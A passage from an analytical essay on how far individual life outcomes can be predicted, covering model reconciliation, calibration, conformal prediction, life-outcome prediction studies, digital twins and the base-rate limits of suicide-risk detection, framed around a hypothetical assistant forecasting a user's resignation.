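The age model's squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.19, since 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Roth and colleagues prove that if two models' forecasts differ by more than ε for a share α of people, then correcting at least one of the models, for one direction of disagreement, lowers its squared error by at least αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so corrections of at least this size must eventually end.

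The procedure also avoids much of the trade-off between narrow and reliable groups, because the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how many facts the models use. Roth and colleagues say this would be true even if the records included the position of every molecule in a person's body. The procedure only measures average outcomes in groups that are large enough to matter, identified by where the models disagree, so it never looks for people who match on all those facts.

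It still needs a fair amount of data. Ignoring constant factors, getting two reasonably good models to agree within 5 points on 95% of people takes about 34,000 records. That is modest for a company with millions of users but far more than the 1,000 people with the user's broad profile.

Roth and colleagues state that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. In the hospital example, both models forecast 40% for older patients who live alone, before and after the corrections, though the actual rate for these patients is 60%. The procedure never examines them because the models never disagree about them. Both models were calibrated at the start, but neither is at the end, because they now forecast 40% only for people whose actual rate is 60%. The corrections still reduced both models' squared error.

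Marx and colleagues found many disagreements, even though disagreements are easy to remove. Roth and colleagues explain that developers usually look for the best model of a fixed type, such as a linear rule or a small decision tree. Two models can be the best of their type and still disagree. In the hospital example, each original model could use only one fact, and the corrected models use two.

The user's complaint in the resignation case is a rival model in this sense. She proposes a lower forecast for people with savings and an offer than for everyone else. When the assistant checks its records, it finds that 80% is 35 points too high for those 200 people, so it should lower their forecast to 45% and raise the forecast for the other 800 to 89%. She can't check this herself because she doesn't have the records. Unless the assistant looks for facts that count in her favour, or lets her name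 some, nobody will contest its forecast.

### Fewer conflicts, but not none

In their 2025 paper, Roth and Tolbert draw a general conclusion from this result. They distinguish the individual reference class problem, which concerns one forecast about one person, from the problem "at scale", which concerns a model that makes forecasts about many people. They argue that when two models disagree about many people, those people form a group large enough to find out which model is wrong. So even though each forecast is arbitrary to some degree, they conclude that an organization does not have to choose between equally good models that treat large numbers of people differently.

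This result is a strong reply to anyone who thinks widespread conflict between models is unavoidable. A hospital that finds its models in conflict can correct them, which is better than picking one. But the result concerns conflicts that someone has found and corrected, so models already in use may still disagree. It helps the assistant's user only if the developer has built a second model and compared the two.

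The result also leaves some people out. Roth and colleagues imagine two reconciled models that agree within one point on 99% of people, and a man named Kasey who is in the other 1%. The models' agreement about everyone else does not help Kasey, and Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They argue that there are few enough people like him for an organization to treat them with more care. It could refer them to a panel of experts or, if it is clear which result the person wants, use the more favourable forecast.

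That second suggestion suits the resignation case because the user has told the assistant what she wants. If one good model put her at 85% and another at 60%, the assistant would use the 60% and send the letter, and no one would have to decide which model is right.

But Kasey's problem may be worse than the 1% suggests. Roth and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the population the records came from. If today's users differ from past users, many more people could be in his position. People with unusual lives also seem more likely to be in that position, because there are fewer outcomes to check their forecasts against. For example, if one model gave the 11 people who match the user on everything 30% and another gave them 50%, we couldn't tell from their outcomes which model was better.

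### Calibration in many groups at once

Reconcile needs two models, but a developer can also test one model against a list of groups. A model is multicalibrated if its average forecast is close to the actual rate in every group on the list. If the hospital's list included older patients who live alone, the hospital would notice that both models gave them 40% when 60% were readmitted. Raising those forecasts by 20 points would lower the squared error again, from 0.19 to 0.18. Roth and colleagues report that a longer list requires only modestly more data. However, each group has to be large enough to measure, and two models can pass every test on the same list and still disagree about many people.

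Lily Hu, in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that no such list gets around the reference class problem. She is replying to writers on algorithmic fairness who say that if a risk score is calibrated within racial groups, it "means the same thing" for people of every race. Her example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds and 80% of white 20-year-olds have the outcome, but the rate is 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. Calibration by race, by age and by the two combined therefore doesn't establish what the score means for Emily.

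Hu then argues that people can use calibration within certain groups to interpret Emily's score only if those groups include the right one for her. If they don't know which group is right, they can't draw the conclusion, and if they do, they can look up the rate in that group and don't need the assurance that calibration was supposed to provide. Multicalibration adds more groups, but in her view it makes progress only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the original problem of choosing the right group.

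This is a convincing argument about what a score means for one person. It rules out defending the assistant by saying "the forecast is calibrated for people like you, so it is your chance". But it doesn't show that adding groups is pointless, and Hu accepts that adding them may make forecasts more accurate. If the group of white women aged 20 is large, 70% is a better estimate for Emily than 80%, for the same reasons that 45% is better than 80% for the user. This holds even if nobody can prove that 70% is the final answer.

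### Why a guarantee for each person is so hard to get

Perhaps the assistant should give a range instead of a single number. It could forecast that the user's life satisfaction in a year will be between 3 and 7 out of 10, with a guarantee that 90% of such ranges contain the actual result. Conformal prediction, a well-known method, provides guarantees like this and requires very few assumptions.

Suppose a developer has a model that forecasts satisfaction, and 99 past users whose outcomes weren't used to build it. The developer measures how far off the forecast was for each of them and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 2 points, every new user gets a range of 2 points on either side of her forecast. As long as new users come from the same population as the 99, a new user's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It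 therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the range contains her outcome. The 90% chance holds even if the model is very inaccurate, though the ranges will then be very wide.

But the 90% is an average over users. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users lead steady lives and 100 lead turbulent ones. The guarantee would still hold if the ranges were right for every steady user and wrong for every turbulent one. A user can't learn from the guarantee whether she is one of the 100.

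A developer who assumes nothing about how profiles relate to outcomes can promise to be right 90% of the time for people with each exact profile, but only by giving ranges that are almost useless. When the records contain enough detail, almost everyone has a profile that no past user had. The records would look the same whether people with such a profile ended the year at 1 out of 10 or at 9. To keep the promise in both cases, the method has to include each of those numbers in the range at least 90% of the time. The same goes for every other number on the scale, so on average the range must cover at least 90% of the scale.

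The developer could settle for correct ranges for 90% of the members of every group that makes up at least 1% of users. A crude way to do this is to use ranges that are right for 99.9% of users overall. Even if the 0.1% of users with wrong ranges were all in one group, and that group was only 1% of users, 90% of its members would still have correct ranges. But such ranges are very wide, and no method can do much better without further assumptions.

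A developer can get narrower ranges in two ways. The first is to guarantee coverage only for groups chosen beforehand, and Roth and colleagues mention algorithms that do this. The developer must then decide which groups to include, which is the reference class problem again. The second is to make an assumption about the world, such as that people with similar profiles have similar years. That assumption is often reasonable, but the developer can't use the records to check whether it holds for someone unlike any past user.

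### Whether deep networks escape the problem

Roth and Tolbert discuss Buchholz's 2023 argument that deep neural networks sometimes overcome the reference class problem. In traditional statistics, a model that uses thousands of facts about each case tends to overfit, meaning it reproduces accidental patterns in its training data and does badly on new cases. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. One explanation is that the usual way of training them favours simple solutions, which give little weight to irrelevant facts. If so, a network would in effect place each case in a very narrow group defined by all the relevant facts and no others.

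Roth and Tolbert disagree, citing model multiplicity, the finding that equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same person. If each network had found the right comparison group for every person, their predictions would match.

That seems to refute the idea that networks solve the problem in general, but Buchholz's claim is more plausible for the particular settings it was about, such as image recognition. When two models give different yes-or-no answers about someone, one of them is wrong. So two models that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases, while two that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on as many as 40%. Networks that are almost always right can therefore rarely disagree. A photograph usually contains everything needed to tell whether it shows a cat. A user's records contain much less of what will decide how her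 next year goes, so a network trained on them could often disagree with other equally accurate models.

### Whether it is a problem at all

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues instead that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". For him, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a choice of what to notice about a situation and a rule for turning that into a number. Even a roulette wheel's odds, which seem objective, depend on ignoring how the ball is moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used such details to predict the results better. If there is no true probability to discover, we cannot criticize any method for missing it.

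Höltgen thinks probabilities are useful because, when they are calibrated, people can use them to predict how many events of a certain kind will happen. A gambler only needs to know how many bets will win when every win pays the same, since it doesn't matter which ones do. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of events, so people should choose one that is calibrated on the sets they care about.

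Höltgen applies this to Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data about women with the same genetic mutation. He thinks she was right to treat it as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on a model and that another method could have given a different number.

Like Hájek's proposal, this deals with the metaphysical problem. It is less successful with the epistemological one, because the assistant's developer and its user care about different sets. Both ways of grouping past users correctly imply 800 worse years among the 1,000 people, since 45% of 200 plus 89% of 800 is about 800. A developer who only wanted the total could use either. The user cares about a set of one, where only a forecast close to 0% or 100% can match what happens.

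Höltgen acknowledges that when someone makes only a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, it is too much to hope that the forecasts for them will be calibrated. He still thinks a method's past calibration gives some reason to trust a single forecast, and he suggests being more averse to risk in these cases. It isn't obvious how to apply this advice to the resignation. Someone worried about a bad year might think it safer for her to stay in the job, while someone worried about wrongly overriding her might think it safer to send the letter.

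He also argues that people should judge general policies instead of single decisions. The assistant's developer could apply this by adopting a policy of using every recorded fact that makes a measurable difference in a reasonably large group, and of choosing the forecast more favourable to the user's wishes when good models still disagree. Nobody would need to know the user's true probability to follow this policy. With the records described here, the assistant would put her probability at 45% and send the letter.

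## How much of a person's future can be predicted

Learning that the user had savings and a job offer lowered her estimated chance of a worse year from 80% to 45%. One more fact, such as why she fell out with her manager, might change the estimate again. If the assistant kept learning about her, its forecast might approach 0% or 100%, and then the choice of comparison group would hardly matter. Or the forecast might stay somewhere in the middle however much the assistant knew.

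Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data of a given kind anyone collects. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model could remove. If the uncertainty about the user's next year is mostly epistemic, her assistant's developer can hope to fix the forecast with more work, but more work of the same kind won't help if it is mostly aleatoric.

### Noise, bias and variance

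A standard formula splits a predictor's error along roughly these lines. Take people who look identical in the records, and let Y be the outcome and f the forecast:

average of (Y − f)² = variance of Y + (average f − average Y)² + variance of f

The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of three terms. The first is noise, which arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. The second is the square of the bias, meaning how far off the forecasts are on average. The third arises because a different sample of past cases in the training data would have produced a different forecast. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls the first term irreducible error and the other two together learning error.

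Suppose 45% is the true rate of worse years among people with savings and an offer. A developer trains the same kind of model on two samples of past users, and one model predicts a rate of 40% for this group while the other predicts 60%. A worse year counts as 1 and any other year as 0.

- **Noise:** even a forecast of exactly 45% would miss everyone by something, and the average squared miss would be 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.
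- **Bias:** the two forecasts average 50%, which is 5 points too high, and 0.05² = 0.0025.
- **Variance:** each forecast is 10 points from that average, and 0.1² = 0.01.

Noise makes up 95% of the total error of 0.26. A bigger sample would bring the two models closer together, and a better type of model might remove the bias, but perfecting both would remove only about 5% of the error.

### Why "irreducible" depends on the records

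Noise is irreducible only for a given set of recorded facts. When the assistant knows just the broad profile, the noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Once it also knows who has savings and an offer, the average noise across the 1,000 people falls to about 0.13. Two extra facts have turned a fifth of the noise into signal, for an R² of 0.19. (The user herself has become harder to predict, because 45% is closer to a coin toss than 80% is. Learning more reduces uncertainty on average, but it can increase it for a particular person.)

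However, new facts can reduce one kind of uncertainty while increasing another. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a plot in which two classes of points overlap. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also leaves large areas where the model has no data, which raises epistemic uncertainty. The assistant had the same problem when it matched the user on everything and found only 11 people.

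Other facts don't exist yet. Her new employer might lose its biggest client in March. She might make a close friend at work, or hate the job and leave after a month. No survey she fills in today can record these things, even if an observer with unlimited knowledge of the present could work them out.

Several recent papers criticize the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss much as Höltgen used the roulette wheel, and concludes that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary a decision about "where to stop refining". It also adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, or doubt about whether the variables and categories are the right ones. The resignation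 case involves a lot of ontological uncertainty. If the user is leaving to nurse her dying father, she may expect a less satisfying year, and even a perfect forecast of her satisfaction would not address her reason for leaving.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against defining epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that data can remove, and cites earlier critics who treat the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility as separate matters. They do seem separate. For example, the user's manager may have privately decided to promote her, which the manager already knows but the assistant has no way of finding out.

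*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities, including the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and the doubt a model would still have after unlimited training. It proposes starting from a decision instead, and defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker should expect from the best choice her beliefs allow. The reducible part is how much new data would reduce that loss. This definition is more useful for the assistant, which needs to know whether anything it could learn before the letter is due would change what it ought to do.

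### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how large the noise is in real lives by running a competition, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Its researchers surveyed parents, teachers and the children, visited homes and tested the children's cognitive development.

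The competitors received 12,942 facts about each child, covering birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken job training. They could see these outcomes for about half the families, and 160 teams built models to predict the rest.

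The best R² for grades was 0.19, and Lundberg and colleagues describe predictability as low for the other five outcomes too. The six are awkward to compare because three were yes-or-no outcomes, and those three differed a lot in how common they were. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports rates of 23% for job training, 21% for layoffs and 6% for eviction.

The winning models also predicted only slightly better than a simple benchmark regression on four variables that an expert had chosen. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the error depended heavily on the family being predicted and very little on the technique. If technique had been the main limit on accuracy, teams using different methods should have made their large errors on different families.

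Six outcomes are a small sample of what can happen to someone, so in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone.

Some outcomes were far more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But the elaborate models did little better than simple ones. When Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on a single fact, the median improvement in R² was 0.01. For height, sex alone gave an R² of only 0.33, but adding height at age 9 raised it to 0.62, which matched the best of the thousands of models.

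Outcomes about parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers. This is mildly encouraging for the assistant, because its user is an adult. Cantrell and colleagues have also analysed only half the families so far, using standard tools. They think newer tools, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data, might do better.

### Why the forecasts missed

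Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the grade forecasts had gone wrong. They chose many children who had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted, and they kept the lead interviewer from knowing which was which.

Some events that affected children's schoolwork happened too late to be measured. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a stable, happy childhood up to age 9. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school. In the term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 out of 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

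In other cases the survey could have recorded the cause but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a while, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04. In Hennessey's case the survey included the right question, but the answer options were too coarse. She said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option on the form, but her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model treated her like every other child who ticked that box and predicted 2.71, but she got 1.25.

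These are explanations after the fact, and a different child might have lost a father and kept up her grades. Forty interviews also can't show how much of the total error each cause produced. But the interviews do give us reason to doubt that a longer questionnaire would have solved the problem. Lundberg and colleagues looked for a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts and didn't find one, because the missing facts, like Meehl's broken legs, differed from case to case.

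Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal in surveys of this kind. They allow exceptions for outcomes that closely follow their own earlier values, as height does, and for forecasts over very short periods, such as a day. The user's resignation fits neither exception well, because the assistant is trying to predict a change a year ahead.

### Deaths in Denmark and births in the Netherlands

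Unlike small surveys, government records cover everyone. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used Danish registers that record jobs, income, addresses and hospital diagnoses day by day in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024). Their model, life2vec, has an architecture similar to a language model's and treats each event as a sentence and a life as a text. They trained it on events from 2008 to 2015 and had it predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. They concluded that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible", in contrast to the pessimism of the Challenge.

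Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported the result as more than 78% accuracy. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* shows that this figure is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy among people who died and its accuracy among survivors, not the share of all its forecasts that came true. Predicting that everyone will survive would be right about nearly everyone but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

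The supplement also gives an F1 score of 0.44. F1 combines the share of deaths a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. For a hypothetical example consistent with both results, suppose 80 of 1,000 people die, and a model flags 56 of them along with 120 survivors. Its balanced accuracy is 78% and its F1 is 0.44, but only about one in three of the people it flags (56 of 176) die.

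Life2vec is still more accurate than the alternatives, though an older type of neural network came within a percentage point of it. Actuarial life tables had a balanced accuracy of 55.5% and a logistic regression 63.9%. Life2vec's own accuracy fell to 73.7% when it was given only part of the employment records and no health records. Savcisens and colleagues also examined five people who died despite being among those the model rated least likely to die. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. According to its documentation, the model is "not intended as a tool to make judgments about specific individuals".

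A Dutch competition gives more direct evidence of how much predictions could still improve. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The researchers could use a survey that included 1,382 people with known outcomes, and some could also use registers covering about six million people.

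The best model using the survey had an F1 of 0.76, and the best using the registers had 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but that model also made smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. Two models trained on the registers, a version of life2vec and a large language model, each scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional model built from decision trees.

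The survey's advantage came largely from data on whether and when people intended to have a child, which the government doesn't record. A model that used only this data scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' survey models did not score higher.

Sivak and colleagues then estimated the best score any model could reach. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determined everything except biological luck in how long conception takes, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. A model given all three facts scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. Chance in reproduction alone therefore rules out perfect forecasts, but it doesn't account for the whole gap between 0.76 and 1. The rest comes from missing data, imperfect methods and luck that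 the simulation left out, such as a break-up or a lost job. Sivak and colleagues add that some of what they counted as luck may be biology that nobody has measured yet.

### Life satisfaction

The assistant is trying to predict satisfaction, which is harder to define than a birth or a death. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the usual models reach an R² of 0.15 at most, and that giving a model many more facts about each person roughly doubled its R². It is an earlier version of the work in which Oparina and colleagues put the ceiling at about 0.30. The gain appeared with ordinary regression as well as machine learning, so the extra facts improved prediction more than the algorithms did. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures* found a similar limit for students, with a model that explained 33.6% of the variation in life satisfaction using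 37 facts and 31.2% using the best five.

An R² of 0.30 leaves a lot of error. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by 2 points on a 10-point scale, the model's predictions would typically be off by about 1.7 points.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that language models misjudge people with very high or very low satisfaction, understate the effect of income, and exaggerate the harm of unemployment and poor health. An assistant with the same bias would be too pessimistic about people who quit without another job. The problem with extremes seems to have persisted. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on profiles of real survey respondents. The models' guesses preserved the broad social patterns but varied much less than people's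 actual answers.

The user is presumably making a forecast too, that she will be happier once she leaves. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people overestimate how strongly, and for how long, events will affect them. Critics such as Linda Levine replied that part of this error comes from how the questions are worded, because people forecast how they will feel about an event but later report how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else.

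Even if Gilbert and Wilson are right, people can overestimate an effect and still predict its direction correctly. Suppose the user rates her life 5 out of 10, expects an 8 after resigning and gets a 6. She greatly overestimated the improvement but was right to expect one. The assistant's case depends on her being wrong about the direction.

To find out whether a person or a model better predicts how satisfied that person will be after resigning, researchers would need to collect both forecasts before the resignation and check them a year later. The Dutch competition made a similar comparison for births, and people's own intentions predicted them nearly as well as the best model did. But that comparison favours the individual, because people who intend to have a child can try to have one, while they can't simply decide to be satisfied.

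### Digital twins

An AI assistant may have years of a user's messages, far more than any survey collects. Researchers have tested whether such detail improves predictions by building "digital twins", language models given one person's data and prompted to answer new questions as that person would.

Early results from digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as particular people would, look impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers ask people the same questions again two weeks later, then divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own. By this measure, twins built from interviews and surveys scored 86% on a national survey, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Another set of twins, based on the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions, was 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% as accurate as the people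 themselves.

This adjustment is sensible because a twin shouldn't have to match a person's earlier answers more consistently than the person does. But it also makes poor forecasts look better. Dividing 71.7% by 87.7% implies that people scored about 82% against their own earlier answers. If random answers scored 63% on those questions, they would reach 77% of the human benchmark.

The 63% comes from a tougher test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same Americans back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article. They compared each person's answers with those of her digital twin and of models given less information about her. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the response scale. The correlation measures how well the predicted answers track differences between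 people.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. Hundreds of personal answers added 1.4 points to that, and the difference between the full twin and the demographic twin was too small to distinguish from chance. The personal data improved the correlation, but even with the best possible rescaling, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an R² of 0.04.

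Peng and colleagues explain how one measure can improve without the other. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each, as the demographic twins were.

The twins weren't especially good at predicting averages either. Their mean answer to a question typically differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, so a researcher could have estimated the human mean about as well by asking ten real people. The twins' answers also varied less than those of their human counterparts on 154 of the 164 outcomes, the same reduced variation that language models show with life satisfaction. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead didn't help,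 though models released since then might do better.

The form of the data may matter more than the amount. Peng and colleagues got very similar results from a summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorted people's past answers into their background, their way of making decisions and their preferences, which was modestly more accurate than using the raw transcript. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that more personal information doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate digital twin.

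Some evidence points the other way. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and the models' predictions were close to or better than those based on genetic data or expert assessments. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, suggest that conventional methods waste information by ignoring the order of events in a life. They trained a large language model on event histories from long-running surveys so that it could also draw on what it had learned from other text. However, a model built on much the same idea had no advantage in the Dutch competition.

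Personal data has made more accurate predictions possible in some cases, most clearly when it included something closely tied to the outcome. Hospital records helped predict deaths, and asking people about their plans helped predict births. Ordinary writing seems to be a weaker source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did worst with people whose personalities were furthest from average.

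## Base rates, thresholds and the people wrongly flagged

An assistant that acts on forecasts about people's lives will sometimes override someone who would have been fine, because those forecasts are uncertain. How often this happens depends partly on how common the bad outcome is. In the resignation case, 80% of past users with the broad profile did worse. But some of the outcomes that AI companies most want to prevent, such as suicide, are rare, and even a good predictor of a rare outcome can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

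### Positive predictive value

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition that the predictor is looking for. It depends on three numbers:

- **r**, the base rate among the people screened
- **s**, the detection rate, or the share of people with the condition whom the predictor flags
- **f**, the false alarm rate, or the share of people without the condition whom it flags anyway

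Out of everyone screened, a share rs have the condition and get a flag, and a share (1 − r)f get a flag without having it. So:

positive predictive value = rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a flag given the condition into the chance of the condition given a flag.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so suppose for illustration that a detector flags 90% of the people who show these signs and 1% of those who don't. Out of a million users, 1,500 show the signs, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500. Although the detector classifies about 99% of all users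 correctly, only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct.

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote on its page. Precision (another name for positive predictive value) trades off against recall (the detection rate), so OpenAI has to "tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

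The false alarm rate makes an enormous difference. Here are the results for three assumed rates, with the detection rate still at 90%.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Wrong flags per million users per week | Share of flags that are right | Unaffected users flagged at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,985 | 12% | 41% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 57% | 5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 93% | 0.5% |

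The last column assumes that false alarms are independent from week to week. An unaffected user has a 99% chance of avoiding a flag in any one week, so under this assumption the chance of avoiding one all year is 0.99⁵², or 59%. Real false alarms probably aren't independent. A crime novelist might set off the detector every week, while most people never would. If the same people set it off every week, only 1% of unaffected users would be flagged during the year, each of them 52 times.

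The 1% false alarm rate is probably too high for whatever system OpenAI used to make its estimate. If OpenAI had simply counted flagged users, that rate would have produced a figure above 1%, not 0.15%. The 0.15% is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers significantly. If the true rate were 0.05%, only 4% of the flags in the original example would be correct.

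### Present distress and later suicide

A detector of this kind looks for something already in the conversation, so a person who reads it can check whether the flag is right. Predicting that someone will later attempt suicide is much harder, and nobody can check the prediction when it is made.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Only about 41% of those who died had expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment. In the 29 studies that followed a group over time, for about nine years on average, 1.7% of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide. The figure was 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3% among everyone else. Explicit plans were a stronger warning sign than thoughts, but only four studies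 looked at plans.

So a flag can correctly identify a user's suicidal thoughts and still be a poor predictor of her death. The flag still matters because suicidal thoughts are a sign of serious distress, and McHugh and colleagues say that everyone who expresses them needs a careful assessment. Some of the people in the studies may also have survived because someone helped them. But an assistant that calls the police because it predicts that a user is about to die is relying on much weaker evidence than one that offers her help in response to the distress she has shown.

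### Attempts to predict suicide

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and hadn't improved over that time. In a summary for clinicians, Franklin and Ribeiro explained that guessing would be right about 50% of the time and that no known risk factor did much better than 60%. They hoped that machine learning could do better by combining hundreds of factors, and cited a model they had built with Colin Walsh that was about 90% accurate.

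The share of that model's flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of the patients in the model's dataset had attempted suicide. The model flagged 98% of those patients and 42% of the others, so 80% of its flags were right. If it flagged people at the same two rates in a population where 1% attempt suicide, about 2% of its flags would be right.

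Models tested on more realistic populations had the same difficulty. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

One of the best-known models uses the health records of people who visit mental health clinics. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of about 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. That group accounted for 43% of all attempts. A stricter cutoff makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more people. When a similar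 model in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* flagged only the top 1%, 11% of the flags were correct, but the model caught only 18% of the attempts.

Two reviews published a month apart in 2025 reached opposite conclusions about models that predict suicide and self-harm. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies of machine learning models and concluded that they are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. From the studies that followed groups of patients, they estimated that about 6% of people flagged for suicide would die by suicide within a year, and about 17% of those flagged for self-harm would harm themselves. More than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide had been classified as low risk. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined 167 models, including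 ones that don't use machine learning, and concluded that blanket criticism of them is "not evidence-based". In tests on new data, the models' median AUC was 0.81, similar to that of models in other areas of medicine.

The evidence in the two reviews conflicts less than their conclusions do. Seyedsalehi and colleagues agree that most of the research is poor. They found that only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on outside data, and that just five had both a good AUC and good calibration. Simon's models are among the five, but the ones that predict deaths overestimated the risk two- to fourfold for the very highest-scoring patients, for whom a doctor would be most likely to intervene.

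A model can therefore pass one review and fail the other. If it is calibrated and gives some patients a 5% risk, a doctor who treats all of them as suicidal will still be wrong about 95% of them. Whether 5% is high enough to act on depends on what the doctor plans to do.

### The threshold for acting

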